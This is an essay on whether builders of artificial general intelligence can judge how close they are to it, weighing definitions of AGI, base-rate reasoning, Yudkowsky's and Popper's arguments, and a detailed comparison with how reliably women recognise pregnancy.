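# Can the builders of artificial general intelligence tell how close they are?

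## What it means to know how close one is

Several large companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the whole range of human intellectual ability, and their leaders often say how near they think it is. They may be able to estimate the remaining work, as someone painting a house can usually say that two walls and the trim are left and will take perhaps three days. Or they may be like someone looking for a ring lost in a field, who can't say how much searching is left, however strongly they feel that the ring is nearby. It is not obvious which situation the leaders are in, or whether they could tell.

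### What counts as AGI

AGI is an AI system that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People who speak of "true" AGI usually mean to distinguish it from programs that do one thing well. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. A chess program is too. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and others once expected winning at chess to require general intelligence. The programs that won did it by searching a tree of moves and replies. Anyone who had taken improvements in chess programs as a sign that AGI was approaching would have badly misjudged how close it was.

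Definitions of AGI differ enough to change the answer. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a demanding test, described in Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity. A company could be a year from meeting OpenAI's definition and nowhere near passing Hassabis's test.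 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI is already here, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

The vagueness has caused trouble in contracts too. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the two companies' attempts to define when that had happened. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. From October 2025 an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

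### Time, ideas and money

The word "close" is no clearer. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people in AI commonly speak of their "timeline", meaning when they expect AGI to arrive, which treats closeness as time left. OpenAI's Charter does the same, but with unusual precision. In it, the company pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

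Closeness can also mean the number of discoveries still needed, or the money and computing power still to be spent. Hassabis has given answers in terms of both time and discoveries. In October 2026 he said AGI was two to three years away. In April, as Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports, he had listed what was missing: learning continuously from experience, better memory, sounder reasoning and more consistency. Turning that list into a date requires guessing how long each discovery will take.

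Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, show that the measures can differ widely. They use the idea of a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily people can divide it and work on the parts at the same time. They point out that the United States could have put 40% of its GDP into military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had a roadmap, a list of the remaining sub-problems, such as isotope separation and explosive lenses, each stated clearly enough for people to start work on it. The Manhattan Project then solved them at a peak cost of about 0.4% of GDP.

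The distance to AGI can likewise be measured in ideas or in money. If the ideas are all in hand and only a much larger version of existing systems is lacking, the builder may still have to spend a great deal, and the time left depends on who is willing to pay. Levin and Maas call this being on the "runway". If instead a single insight is missing, one that would make existing machines generally intelligent at almost no cost, there is hardly any money left to spend, but nobody can tell whether the idea will come next week or in thirty years. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought a less dramatic case most likely, in which more basic research had to come before anyone could draw up a roadmap, and vast spending would have been premature.

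Governments have misjudged how close they were to AGI before. From 1983 to 1993 the US military's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative to pursue what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas say that the agency in effect believed it was on the runway, though it had only a primitive understanding of what AGI would involve.

### Open-ended goals

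Whether anyone can judge how close a goal is depends a good deal on the kind of goal. Roitblat borrows the idea of a well-structured problem from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Such a problem, like chess, has a known starting state, a set of possible moves and a definite test for a solution. Nobody knows in advance what steps an open-ended research goal requires, and often nobody knows what the test of success should be.

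One of Roitblat's examples illustrates what it is like to work on a problem without known steps. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a checkerboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares. A person can lay dominoes for weeks, and the hundredth attempt is no nearer to an answer than the first. They have no sign that they are close until they notice that every domino covers one red square and one black, and that the missing corners were both red. There are 32 black squares left and only 30 red, so the task is impossible.

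Roitblat argues that general intelligence is itself an ill-structured problem, and that no one can estimate quantitatively how close anyone is to achieving it. The second claim is plausible if the first is true. Someone who thinks that existing methods need only more computing power would reply that the steps are mostly familiar and the main obstacle is expense. People who disagree about whether builders can tell how close they are therefore disagree partly about what remains to be done.

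### Three claims that sound alike

People arguing about this tend to confuse three claims. The awareness claim is that builders who are close will know it. The accuracy claim is that builders who feel close are close. The silence claim is that builders who do not know they are close are not close.

The silence claim follows from the awareness claim, because if every builder who is close knows it, a builder who does not know it is not close. The accuracy claim does not follow, because builders who are far away might feel just as sure as those who are close. Fluent French speakers presumably know they are fluent, but plenty of other people wrongly believe that they are too.

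Yudkowsky (2008) gives an example in *Above-Average AI Scientists*. At twelve, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson set out to write a program that would pass the Turing test by passing for a human in conversation. He wrote a good interface and the part that splits up the user's sentences, and by his own account "only got stuck" on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. He was nearly done if one counted finished parts. Yudkowsky thought that many adults in the small AGI field of the time similarly lacked knowledge they needed and didn't realize it, which is why he did not panic when yet another project announced general intelligence in five years. This is one observer's impression of people he met at conferences, not based on a count, but it is enough to show how the accuracy claim can fail.

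Philosophers have long debated a similar pair of claims about our own minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes self-consciousness as infallible if believing some fact about oneself guarantees that it is true, and as self-intimating if the truth of the fact guarantees that one is aware of it. Infallibility corresponds to the accuracy claim and self-intimation to the awareness claim. Both have been heavily criticized, even though they should be easier to defend for a person's own mind than for a fact about the outside world, such as the distance to AGI.

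One of these attacks applies rather well here. Timothy Williamson called a condition "luminous" if a person in it is always in a position to know they are in it, and argued in 2000 that hardly any condition is luminous. *Are We Luminous*, by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, defends his argument. Suppose a project moves from far to close in steps too small for the builder to notice. If the builder knows at step 100 that the project is close, it must also have been close at step 99, since otherwise the builder, who cannot tell the two steps apart, would have been right only by luck. By the awareness claim, the builder also knows at step 99 that the project is close, so it was close at step 98, and so on back to the first day, when it plainly was not. There must therefore be a stage at which the builder is close and cannot know it. This rules out perfect awareness but doesn't show how long the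 stage lasts, and a stage of only a week would not matter.

### What a feeling of closeness is worth

Few people would defend any of these claims without exceptions, so it helps to restate them as rates. The hit rate is the share of builders close to AGI who judge that they are close. The false-alarm rate is the share of builders not close to AGI who judge that they are close. The base rate is the share of all builders who are close, whatever they judge. The awareness claim amounts to a hit rate of 100%, and the accuracy claim to a false-alarm rate of zero.

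Here is an example with invented numbers. Of 100 projects, one is close. The hit rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate 20%, which would make these builders fairly good judges. Multiplying everything by ten keeps the projects whole:

| | Feels close | Does not feel close | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not close | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 207 | 793 | 1,000 |

Of the 207 projects that feel close, 9 are, or about 4%. Of the 793 that do not, 1 is, or about 0.1%. Even with decent judgment, then, a builder who feels close is wrong 22 times out of 23, simply because there are so many more projects that can produce a false alarm than a true one. (A hundred projects is not a wild number. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites a count of over forty organizations doing active research on AGI as of 2017.)

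The feeling is still evidence. With it, the odds that a project is close are 4.5 times as high (the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate), and its absence divides them by 8. But the odds started at 1 to 99, so the false-alarm rate would have to fall below about 0.9% for a feeling of closeness to be right more often than not in this example.

The results depend heavily on the base rate. Levin and Maas imagine ten national sprints toward AGI, of which nine are premature. At that base rate, and with the same skill at judging, builders who think they are close have a one-in-three chance of being right. If 90 projects in 100 were close, even builders who did not think they were close would have a 53% chance of being close. The silence claim therefore follows from the awareness claim when awareness is perfect, but a hit rate of 90% does not guarantee even a weakened version of it. In the original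 example, a builder's silence is reassuring mostly because hardly any builders were close to begin with.

The inside view judges a project from its own details, such as what already works, what is missing and how fast the results are improving, while the outside view starts from a base rate, which is how often similar projects succeeded. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took some of the outside view in a 2023 interview that *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* quotes. He said that optimistic people working on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take, and that he grounds himself by thinking about the self-driving car. But it is hard to decide which projects count as similar to an AGI project. The share that were close is tiny among all the projects that have ever announced AGI as their aim. It could be much larger among the handful of companies with the best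 systems in 2026, but we can't tell how much larger from past records.

Whether builders can tell how close they are matters for funding, because the idea of AGI has, by Musser's account, steered trillions of dollars in investment. It also matters for safety, since people may put off preparing if they believe AGI is distant, a habit Yudkowsky criticizes in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Public warnings depend on it too. If builders cannot tell, a warning that waits for them will come too late, and warning the public whenever one of them feels close will produce too many false alarms.

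There are three main views on whether builders would know how close they are. Some people think they would, because anyone far enough along could sense how little was left. Others think they can't, because nobody can identify the missing piece of an open-ended project before finding it. Still others distrust both confidence and doubt from inside a lab, and think only outside measurement can show how far there is to go.

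## The view that a builder would know, and the comparison with pregnancy

The best argument that builders would know how close they are rests on the premise that nobody can build a mind without understanding minds. An engineer who understands steam engines can look at a half-built one and say that the boiler is done and the valves are not. Similarly, someone close to finishing a mind would understand most of the design and could say what it still lacks, and a builder who couldn't say this would probably be nowhere near finished.

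The builder knows by comparing what they have with what the design needs, rather than relying on a hunch, and a competent colleague could check the comparison.

### The unknown X

This argument draws largely on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI and had once planned to build AGI himself. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says he almost never heard people in the field say that they intend to build an AGI, that they can't do it yet because they don't know X, and that they are trying to find out X. He challenged his readers to name anyone else who said all of this. Instead, he heard either "I know how to build AGI" or "I work on narrow AI because I don't know how".

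Filling in the X is harder than it looks. *Dreams of AI Design* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes the basic work of AI as explaining thinking in terms of parts that do not think. Suppose someone wants a program that plays good chess. They can say that good moves are the ones likely to win, that those are the prudent ones, and that prudent moves are the ones that defeat the opponent, but these definitions are circular. They make progress only when they think of a search tree, which a machine can work through without knowing what "prudent" means. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies and its own answers to those, scores the final positions, and works backward, assuming each player chooses their best move.

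Another of his examples is a burglar alarm. Someone who hears their alarm go off suspects a burglar, but drops the suspicion if they learn there was a small earthquake. Nobody finds this difficult, but a designer has to work out that two unrelated causes become rival explanations once their common effect has occurred before they can make a machine do it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the mathematics.

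Someone who has never heard of search trees or of Pearl doesn't notice that this knowledge is missing. Yudkowsky argues that this is because the brain does nearly all the work of thinking unconsciously, and people don't feel it taking over. A person who designs an AI therefore fills the holes in the design with their own intelligence without noticing. Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood, and that people were calmer than animals because their brains were larger. Someone who believed this could try to make a computer more thoughtful by cooling it, and would feel that they had a theory. Yudkowsky thinks the fundamental skill in learning AI is to tell a real explanation from one like this, and so to know that "you aren't done yet, nor even really started".

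He also suggests how an outsider can check. If a builder promises an AI that will do something "just like humans", an investor should ask what the program does and why it will work, and not accept humans as an example. Planes would fly just as well if there had never been birds. A builder who can answer only by pointing at the brain hasn't yet found the X.

The same point has come up in online arguments about how hard AGI will be. One participant compared it to colonizing Mars, which is a daunting job but not a mysterious one. The reply was that anyone can write a to-do list for Mars, with rockets, fuel supply and life support on it, and that nobody could do so for AGI. The first participant did have a list of a kind. He thought an AGI might consist of thousands or even millions of narrow programs, one for chess, one for walking, one for booking flights. His critics wanted to know what would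 happen once all of them were in place, and why the result would be a mind rather than a large collection of programs. A list of parts shows how much work is left only if its author can explain why the parts, put together, would do the job. (As another participant pointed out, somebody might still find the right way to divide the problem, and AGI would then be like Mars after all.)

### Confident and far away

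The essays support the claim that builders who don't know they are close to artificial general intelligence are not close. A builder who can't say what is missing lacks the understanding needed to finish the work.

The ignorance that keeps a builder far from the goal can also hide the distance, which gives reason to doubt that builders who feel close are close. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky recalls lunch with the head of a funded AGI project at a major corporation, who had better credentials and more experience than Yudkowsky, and a great deal of computing power. He turned out to be a creationist. He was trying to build a general intelligence while rejecting the accepted account of how the only known one came about, and it had not occurred to him that this might be a problem. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project.

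Builders can't learn much about how close they are by comparing themselves with other people, because "it's hard to distinguish the grades above your own". Yudkowsky points out that the best physicist in ancient Greece could hardly have imagined Newton. A builder can likewise be ahead of every rival and still be very far from the goal. When he was young, Yudkowsky compared himself with other people who had announced that they would build AGI and, by his own account, became much too impressed with himself.

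He thought the makeup of the field made this worse. In the early days, able people such as John McCarthy worked on human-level AI because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, he believed, people of that caliber could see the difficulty and mostly worked on other things. Peter Norvig, for example, became research director at Google. He thought those who still announced AGI as their aim were disproportionately people who had not grasped the problem. If that is right, self-declared builders had a higher false-alarm rate than AI researchers in general.

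Builders also had reasons to sound surer than they were. According to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a researcher at an AGI conference who had working code got respect, and one who needed only funding to start writing it got some respect. One who said "I'm not ready to write code" lost status at once. Some researchers had already raised venture capital by promising returns in five years. Yudkowsky criticizes himself too. In 2001 he could not bring himself to stop and say that he didn't know how to proceed, partly because he feared what others would think and partly because he had absorbed the same attitude. He says he saw his mistake only in late 2002. So even a builder who knows how much is missing may not tell the public.

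Yudkowsky had his own approach to promote, and some of his readers objected at the time. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* compared his plan to spending a lifetime thinking about the great American novel before writing it. The comparison has some force, because people often learn what a design lacks by building a bad version of it, and a builder who waits to know everything it needs before starting may never find out. The field has also changed. Yudkowsky allowed that a breakthrough might bring stronger people back to AGI, and several of the world's richest companies now hire for it.

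Leaders in the field now readily say what they don't know how to do. Demis Hassabis's list of what is missing is in much the form that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008. By the argument from understanding, this should be a good sign, but such lists are easy to write and they don't agree. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Two, continual learning and reliability, match items on Hassabis's list fairly well. Hassabis is willing to estimate a date, whereas the other list comes with a warning that it is hard to predict how long basic science will take.

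The lists of what is missing also get longer. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues that people are so impressed by a new model that they can't see what it lacks until a better one arrives. Its example is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said at the press briefing for GPT-5 that AGI would come when AI systems could learn continuously. The writer had never heard Altman mention that gap before. A builder with two items left on the list may be about to discover three more, so being able to name some of the missing capabilities is much weaker evidence than being able to name them all. The argument from understanding requires the complete list, and it is hard to see how a builder could be sure of having it.

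### The comparison with pregnancy

Some people argue for this view by comparing AGI research to pregnancy, without relying on a theory of design. A woman who is eight months pregnant does not wonder whether she is pregnant, and they say a researcher far along the path to AGI would likewise know it. They conclude that a researcher who has to ask is not far along.

This argument differs from Yudkowsky's but supports the same claim. A woman can know that she is pregnant without understanding how an embryo develops. For thousands of years before anyone had seen a human egg cell, women knew from signs such as missed periods, nausea and eventually the child's movements. If the comparison holds, a builder could know that AGI was near without being able to explain how their system worked.

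Pregnancy has another advantage as a comparison, which is that doctors have counted how often women are right about it.

*Trends in Timing of Pregnancy Awareness Among US Women* (Branum and Ahrens, 2017) used a national survey covering 17,406 pregnancies. On average, the women learned they were pregnant at 5.5 weeks. Doctors usually count from the last period, so that is roughly a week and a half after the first missed period. In 23% of cases the woman found out at seven weeks or later, more often among younger women and in unintended pregnancies. The survey left out pregnancies that ended in abortion or adoption, which may well have removed some of the late discoveries. It also relied on women's memories of events up to five years earlier. Other figures are similar. *One in three people learn they're pregnant past six weeks' gestation*, from the reproductive health research group ANSIRH,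 reports that about one in five find out after seven weeks. *Alcohol, Tobacco and Illicit Drug Use During Pregnancy* reports a median of four weeks in a Belgian group from 2022 to 2024.

Many women don't know they are pregnant at the start, but the comparison is with a woman well into a pregnancy, and few are still unaware by then. For *Denial of pregnancy* (2002), Wessel and Buscher asked all 19 of Berlin's obstetric hospitals to report women who had not known they were pregnant. Over one year, with 29,462 deliveries, 62 women were still unaware after 20 weeks, or 1 in 475. Twelve of them, 1 in 2,455 of all deliveries, found out when they went into labor with a baby able to survive. *Le déni de grossesse* (2013) reports similar rates at a hospital in Angers, France, between 2005 and 2009. There, 2.3 women per 1,000 births discovered the pregnancy between weeks 20 and 38, and 0.3 per 1,000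 only at the birth. Chechko, Losse and Nehls, in *Pregnancy Denial* (2023), give a range of 1 in 300 to 1 in 516 for Europe and the United States, which makes an unnoticed pregnancy at that stage more common than triplets.

The share of pregnant women who know they are pregnant therefore rises from about 77% before the seventh week to about 99.8% halfway through and 99.96% by labor. If anything, the later figures are too low, because some women whom doctors class as "in denial" do know, in some sense, and carry on as if they didn't. The awareness claim is very nearly true of pregnancy.

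### The women who did not know

Most of the exceptions have an ordinary explanation. Chechko and colleagues reviewed the twelve case reports published over ten years. In five, the woman had a mental disorder. Two women seem to have shut out a fact they could not have coped with. In the other five, the usual signs were weak or missing, and the women were convinced they could not be pregnant.

Women who don't realize they are pregnant often have reason to think they aren't. *Denial of reproductive potential* cites a French study in which 75% of such women had been using contraception and 86% kept having what they took for periods. Weight gain and tiredness have many other causes, and a woman who has ruled out pregnancy will attribute them to one of those. Women who have been pregnant before can also miss the signs. Three of the women whom Chechko and colleagues discuss were 38 or older, with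 three, seven and eight children.

Outsiders missed the signs too. *Restorative justice in a case of traumatic birth following an unperceived pregnancy* reports that doctors overlooked the pregnancy in 38% of cases in the Berlin study.

A builder could miss AGI in the same way. Someone who is certain that their method can't produce general intelligence will find another explanation for each surprising result, perhaps that the system had memorized the answers. About one pregnant woman in 475 still doesn't know she is pregnant at the halfway point. There is no reason to think that missing AGI would be as rare, since builders have no agreed list of signs to look for.

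### False alarms

One study supports the accuracy claim even more strongly than the awareness claim. In *Ruling out early trimester pregnancy when implementing community-based deworming programs* (2020), St-Denis, Blouin and colleagues sent midwives and trainee midwives door to door in a poor district of Iquitos, in the Peruvian Amazon. They asked 1,203 women a series of questions and then gave each a urine test. When asked "Are you pregnant?", 85 women said yes, and all 85 were. The test found another 21 pregnant women who had not said yes. That is a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of zero, although with 1,097 women who weren't pregnant, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3%. Even a rate of 0.3% would be low enough to make a feeling of closeness trustworthy in the invented example of 100 projects.

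Not saying yes was also informative, since only 1.9% of the women who did not say yes were pregnant, compared with nearly 9% of all the women. When the researchers added further questions, they caught more of the missed pregnancies but also got more false alarms.

These results somewhat overstate how well women can tell by intuition. The pregnant women in the survey were at every stage, and those who said they were pregnant were asked how they had confirmed it, so some were presumably repeating the result of an earlier test. St-Denis and colleagues also cite a study of 283 women who had missed a period and come to a clinic for a test, in which neither the women's own judgment nor their symptoms predicted the result very accurately. The difference is to be expected, because a household survey includes many women for whom the answer is obvious, and they rarely go to a clinic to find out. The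 builders whose closeness people argue about are more like the women at the clinic, since nobody needs to ask about a project that has obviously failed or succeeded.

In false pregnancy, or pseudocyesis, a woman who is not pregnant firmly believes that she is and develops signs of pregnancy. Her belly swells, her periods may stop, and her breasts may produce milk. *Endocrinology and physiology of pseudocyesis* also lists apparent movements of a child, and labor pains at the expected date. The condition can last nine months. So a woman can, without being pregnant, have nearly every sign that the pregnancy comparison relies on, in the usual order.

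Azizi and Elyasi (2017), in *Biopsychosocial view to pseudocyesis*, warn that there are no reliable figures on how common false pregnancy is. They cite estimates of one case per 250 pregnancies in the United States in 1940, and between one and six per 22,000 deliveries in 2007. Even at the 1940 rate, a woman who was sure she was pregnant was right more than 99% of the time. This certainty was probably less reliable in other groups. A report from Sudan found one false pregnancy among 160 women being treated for infertility, who presumably had far fewer real pregnancies than other women their age.

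The decline since 1940 has at least two possible causes. Azizi and Elyasi cite reports that women in developed countries usually find out whether they are pregnant from a test or ultrasound within the first three months, while women in poor rural areas may not see a doctor until they feel labor pains. Families in rich countries also want fewer children, and a strong desire for a child is a large part of the condition. The condition is more common where a childless wife risks divorce or her husband marrying again. Most patients give up the belief when a doctor shows them that they are not pregnant, though some keep changing doctors in search of a different answer.

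The comparison between a founder who has promised investors AGI in five years and a woman with a false pregnancy is loose, since the founder is not ill. But both have a lot at stake in one answer, and in false pregnancy that seems to be enough to produce the feeling of being pregnant and some of the evidence for it. This is another reason to doubt that builders can accurately tell how close they are to AGI when nobody can run a test.

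### Knowing the stage

Knowing that one is pregnant is different from knowing how far along one is, and people who use the comparison tend to confuse the two. Women are much worse at judging how far along they are. St-Denis and colleagues note that dating a pregnancy from the last period is unreliable, with errors in both directions, even when the woman is certain of the date. Symptoms are an even less precise guide, since nausea and tiredness come at different times for different women and some never have them. An ultrasound scan in the first three months usually dates the pregnancy to within about a week. Later scans are less accurate, because fetuses grow at different rates.

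A builder who asks whether AGI is near already knows that a project is under way and wants to know how far along it is, much as a pregnant woman might want to know whether she is in her second month or her eighth. Even pregnant women, who have advantages that builders lack, judge this more accurately with an instrument than by how they feel.

### What pregnant women have and builders lack

People know that missed periods and morning sickness can signal pregnancy because billions of women have been pregnant before. No one has yet built a system that everyone accepts as AGI, so nobody can say what builders typically observe six months beforehand. Builders do have the history of earlier AI systems, but it has often misled them. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* cites Moravec's paradox, that the things people find easiest are often the hardest to teach a machine, and adds that people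 are still regularly surprised by which tasks turn out to be easy for machines.

Pregnancy also follows a fixed sequence and takes about nine months. A woman who knows she is in week 30 knows roughly when the baby is due, because the remaining stages are the same for everyone and happen without her having to invent them or work on them. AGI research stops if the money runs out or nobody has the next idea, and there is no standard order in which the ideas must come. A builder may learn that a system has reached some level of ability without learning how long the next level will take. This is probably the worst failure of the comparison, because knowing the current stage is no longer enough to work out how much is left.

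A pregnancy test is cheap, takes a few minutes, and gives a result that does not depend on what the woman hopes. Such tests took a long time to develop. According to *False-positive urine pregnancy tests*, Egyptian women around 1350 B.C. urinated on wheat and barley seeds and took sprouting as a sign of pregnancy. When researchers tried this method in the 1960s, it was right almost 70% of the time. Medieval "piss-prophets" judged by the color of the urine. Disposable kits appeared in 1976, and modern ones detect the pregnancy hormone more than 99.5% of the time when it is at the level they are designed for.

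Wearable sensors may soon detect pregnancy earlier than tests do. *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection* describes 30 pregnancies in women who wore temperature sensors. In 29 of them, an alert based on body temperature would have come before the positive test, typically five or six days after conception instead of about two weeks. The researchers worked this out afterward from stored data on a small group, so the result is promising but preliminary. Still, it suggests that an outside measurement could have revealed a pregnancy before the woman knew about it.

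AGI research has only a partial equivalent of the pregnancy test. Companies can test what a system does today as often as they like, and the results don't depend on anyone's mood. But they can't check a test of how close AGI is the way doctors checked the pregnancy test, by waiting nine months, many times over, to see who had a baby.

Finally, a woman is either pregnant or not. Two doctors who examine her may disagree for a while, but they mean the same thing by the word. Greg Brockman and Hassabis disagree about whether AGI has already arrived, though they quite possibly agree about what current systems can do. *agi (disambiguation)* asks in its subtitle whether people will know AGI when they see it. If the answer depends on the definition, a builder could know everything about their own system and still be unable to say whether it was close to AGI.

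AGI research therefore has part of one of these advantages, the independent test, and almost none of the others. Women judge late pregnancy well because it has signs and there is long experience of what those signs mean. Their record gives little reason to expect AGI builders, who have little of either, to judge as well.

### Building without understanding

The main objection to the argument from understanding is that builders no longer need to understand what they build. Engineers of a modern AI system choose the general structure of its neural network, a large web of simple calculations, and a method of training it. A computer then adjusts billions of numbers in the network, a little at a time, to improve its answers, so nobody writes out the system's abilities by hand. The engineers understand the training method well, but they cannot read the finished numbers as a design and often can't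 explain how the system does what it does.

In *Dreams of AI Design* Yudkowsky made fun of people who set out to build "a massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain" and were shocked when nothing much happened. That was reasonable in 2008, but the strongest AI systems are now neural networks. Their builders could not have listed the missing pieces as a chess programmer could have listed the search tree. In many cases, training with more data and computing power was enough. Someone who applied the argument from understanding to these builders would have concluded that they were nowhere near systems they were about to have.

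At the end of *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding, by keeping lucky successes and building on them. He thought a crowd of ordinary researchers who shared their successes might produce an AI in the same way, with about as little control over the result. He considered the crowd dangerous, but not the individual researchers. But if the crowd can succeed, one of its members will take the last step, and that person may have no more idea of what is missing than anyone else.

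A working system can also arise in other ways without anyone having a full theory of it. Markets function although nobody in them understands the whole economy. Someone who copied a human brain closely enough might get a mind without knowing how minds work, though knowing which features to copy would itself take a good deal of knowledge. They might even be able to judge how close they were by measuring how much of the brain was left to scan. So people may not need to understand intelligence either to build it or to know how close they are.

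People who think that builders would know can reply that the makers of trained systems still run them and see what they do. The pregnancy comparison is more useful here than the argument from understanding, because it never required the mother to understand anything. Part of the public seems to believe something similar about AI companies. *agi (disambiguation)* mentions two phrases that believers in San Francisco like to repeat, "Feel the AGI" and "What did Ilya see?" The second assumes that Ilya Sutskever saw something inside OpenAI that outsiders did not.

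The reply is sound but limited. A company that had trained an AGI would probably find out fairly soon by using it, before anyone outside did. But the company might take a while to discover everything the system could do, just as people find out what a model lacks only when they have a better one to compare it with.

But having an AGI is different from being close to one. A builder sees the results of the present system, and a system that is not yet an AGI fails at some things that people can do, whether the builder is one training run away from success or ten. To tell the difference, the builder would need the failures to change in some recognizable way as AGI gets nearer, and would need to know what the change means without having seen it before.

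## The view that a builder cannot know

Some people think even a builder with excellent judgment and full access to the work could not tell how close AGI was. The view rests on four main arguments. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict a discovery. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that the steps toward an ambitious goal rarely look like progress. Timothy Williamson argued that people can be in a condition without being able to know it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AGI will arrive without any warning sign that everyone accepts. Any of these arguments could fail without weakening the others, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

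### Predicting an idea nobody has had

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper, a philosopher of science, attacked the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know. If so, no scientific method can predict the course of history.

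The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the point about knowledge with a story he credits to Popper. In the Old Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first struggles to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, then realizes that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years, because he has just invented it. To predict an invention, a person has to describe it, and describing a radically new idea amounts to having it.

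The argument applies to AGI only if at least one radically new idea is missing and a builder can't judge the distance to AGI without knowing what that idea is. If both are true, the builder can't judge the distance until someone has the idea, which is too late for a forecast.

MacIntyre's argument applies only to what is radically new. He says a flying machine was new but not radically new, because anyone who has the idea of a bird and the idea of a machine can put them together. Jules Verne's descriptions of flying machines, written long before anyone built an airplane, are therefore not a counterexample. MacIntyre adds that he means predictions with good reasons behind them, which Verne did not have. Anyone who knows about people and computers can likewise describe AGI, but nobody can describe in advance what will make it work.

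Popper's argument doesn't seem to prevent a builder from knowing that just one idea is missing. It prevents anyone from describing a new solution in advance, but people often know what a solution must do before they know what it is. Somebody who has never seen a wheel can want a way to move a heavy stone without dragging it. Physicists could list isotope separation as a sub-problem of the atomic bomb before they had a method that worked on the necessary scale.

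It is hard to count the missing ideas, because a description of a job doesn't reveal how many ideas the job will take. Scott Aaronson's childhood conversation program was missing just one thing, but that thing contained most of the field of AI. To know that exactly one idea is missing, a builder must know that everything else will work once it is added, and often the only way to find out is to get the idea, add it and run the system.

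In a passage that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, Popper allowed many kinds of social prediction and ruled out only those about developments that new knowledge may influence. The best objection to applying his argument to AGI is that if today's methods need only more computing power, the remaining work is mostly construction, which people can often predict fairly well. But a builder would first have to know that no new idea is needed. DARPA in effect believed in 1983 that none was, and it was wrong. Under Popper's argument, then, builders can still say "if our methods are enough, we are two years away", but they may have no good way of checking whether their methods are enough.

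MacIntyre has another argument, from mathematics, which is less convincing. The logician Alonzo Church showed that no mechanical procedure can sort all the statements of arithmetic correctly into those that have a proof and those that don't. MacIntyre concludes that no computer program could pick out statements that mathematicians have not yet proved but will prove within ten years. But he asks the program to identify only some of these statements, and Church's result rules out only a procedure that gets every case right. A computer can find some provable statements just by searching for proofs. (It would then have the proofs already, so this is the wheel again.)

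MacIntyre also gives two reasons why dates are hard to predict even when no new idea is involved. People can't predict the outcome of decisions they have yet to make, and competitors try to mislead one another. An AI company's schedule may depend on whether it decides to build a larger data center next year, and on its false beliefs about its rivals. These reasons apply to closeness in time but hardly to closeness in ideas. They also prove less than MacIntyre wanted, since a company that controls its own budget can usually say a fair amount about the next twelve months. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected his broader doubts about predicting social events, which she took to imply that there could never be any social science.

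### Stepping stones that look like something else

Popper's argument concerns the missing idea. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the computer scientists Stanley and Lehman focus more on the work that comes before it. They doubt that builders can tell whether that work is bringing them closer.

It began with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw a page of small computer-generated images, mostly blobs at first, and clicked on the ones they liked. The computer made slightly altered copies of those, the visitor chose again, and the process repeated. Visitors could save a picture for anyone else to continue from. Over time they produced recognizable butterflies, skulls and cars. Stanley got his car by starting from another visitor's picture of an alien's face. As he bred it, the eyes moved down and began to look like wheels. If he had wanted a car from the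 beginning and picked the most carlike image each time, he would have had no reason to choose the alien.

Brian Woolley and Stanley then tested whether breeding could produce a picture chosen in advance. They took images that visitors had already bred, used each as a target, and had a computer keep whichever candidates looked most like it. The program usually failed, although it ran for far more generations than the visitors had needed. Visitors had reached these pictures by the same kind of breeding, so the targets were reachable, but a picture's similarity to the target was a bad guide to whether it would eventually lead there.

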